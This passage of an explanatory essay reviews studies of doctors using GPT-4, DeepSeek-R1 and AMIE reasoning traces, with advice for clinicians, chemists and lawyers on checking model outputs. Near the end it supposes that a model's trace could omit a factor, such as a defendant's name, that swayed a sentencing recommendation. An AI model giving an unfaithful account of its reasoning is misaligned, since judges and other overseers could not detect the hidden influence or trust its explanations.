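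Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who received step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The table shows how often radiologists adopted the model's diagnosis.

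| Advice | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues believe that the step-by-step format helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. It helped much more than the list of five diagnoses, but no more than a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of its overall advantage over the latter came from the model, which got 16 of the 20 cases right in the step-by-step format and 15 in the other. The radiologists also adopted correct diagnoses at least as often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong as when it was right, so they apparently didn't reject answers because of flaws in the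 reasoning.

In *Bridging the experience gap*, Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that help from DeepSeek-R1 made junior anaesthesiologists' care plans much more accurate on average, but that errors were poorly detected. They randomly assigned 32 juniors to plan care for 20 written scenarios, either alone or with the model. The assisted group wrote their own plans first, then revised them after reading the model's analysis. This group scored 86 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 62 for the unaided juniors and 92 for senior colleagues.

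In five scenarios, the researchers inserted errors into the advice, such as confusing micrograms with milligrams. The juniors caught 22 of the 80 errors they encountered (28%). They did worst with a false statement about how quickly a drug acts, which only two of 16 noticed. Making their own plan first didn't seem to protect them from missing errors. The study had no group that saw the recommendations without the analysis, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning made the errors harder to spot.

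### Traces in a working clinic

There is less evidence from real clinics, and it is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so the physicians probably weren't copying the assessments wholesale. But the comparison would easily miss a few wrong suggestions that physicians accepted.

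Brodeur and colleagues doubt that showing physicians AMIE's traces would improve their diagnoses. The model's confidence rose during a conversation whether or not its final list contained the right diagnosis, and didn't predict its accuracy. But the clinicians never saw the traces, so this is an inference. A physician might still notice that a trace didn't account for a symptom, even if the model's confidence was unreliable.

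The researchers' practical objection is stronger. They withheld the traces largely because clinicians would not have had time to read them before seeing patients. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read even the conversation or its summary.

An independent check may help more than asking physicians to read more closely. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the accuracy figure and the ratings together,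 so either could be responsible for the gain.

### Chemistry, medicine and law

A chemist can often check a model's answer with an experiment. If a new molecule dissolves as well as the model predicted, a false sentence in the trace doesn't change the result. But experiments take time and money, so she might hope to use the traces to choose which molecules to make. At Chem-R's rates, 100 answers with clean traces would include about 43 right ones, compared with 41 in a random 100. That difference hardly justifies reading all those traces by hand.

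A chemist would do better to run software checks on the proposed molecules than to review the reasoning trace. The trace deserves her attention when she has to act on one of its claims before the experiment gives a result, for example that an intermediate is stable or that a reaction is safe to scale up. She should confirm such claims from another source.

Physicians often have no comparable test. In the AMIE study, a diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for only 46 of the 98 patients. For the others, the reference was a clinician's judgement. Some complaints also resolve before anyone establishes the cause. A physician may therefore never learn that she accepted a wrong answer, or may learn it only after treatment has begun.

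A clinician with limited time should look first for important findings that the trace ignores. She should also check doses, contraindications and quoted results against the patient's record or a drug reference, because the junior anaesthesiologists missed most errors of this kind when they relied on their own reading. If a flaw could change the treatment, she should work through the case again without the model. She should not abandon a diagnosis because of a trivial flaw if the other evidence supports it.

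Before buying a model, hospitals can ask for its accuracy on patients like their own, and for the rate of flawed traces among right answers and among wrong ones. Without both rates, they can't calculate how a flawed trace changes the chance that an answer is right.

Legal professionals have to give sound reasons as well as correct answers. Courts generally have to explain their judgments so that the losing party can understand and challenge them, and lawyers have to support their claims with real legal authority. A correct outcome based on the wrong provision is therefore defective work, and the argument that accuracy is enough is weakest in law.

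A trace's faithfulness matters less when a lawyer checks an argument and adopts it as her own, since the argument's merit doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters much more if a judge relies on a model's sentencing recommendation. Something the trace leaves out, such as the defendant's name, could have influenced the recommendation, and the judge could not detect this by confirming that the legal argument is sound.

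A lawyer should read each cited provision or case in an official source, in the version that applied on the relevant date, and confirm that it governs the dispute. If she can't reconstruct the argument from those sources, she shouldn't use the conclusion, even if the model is usually right.
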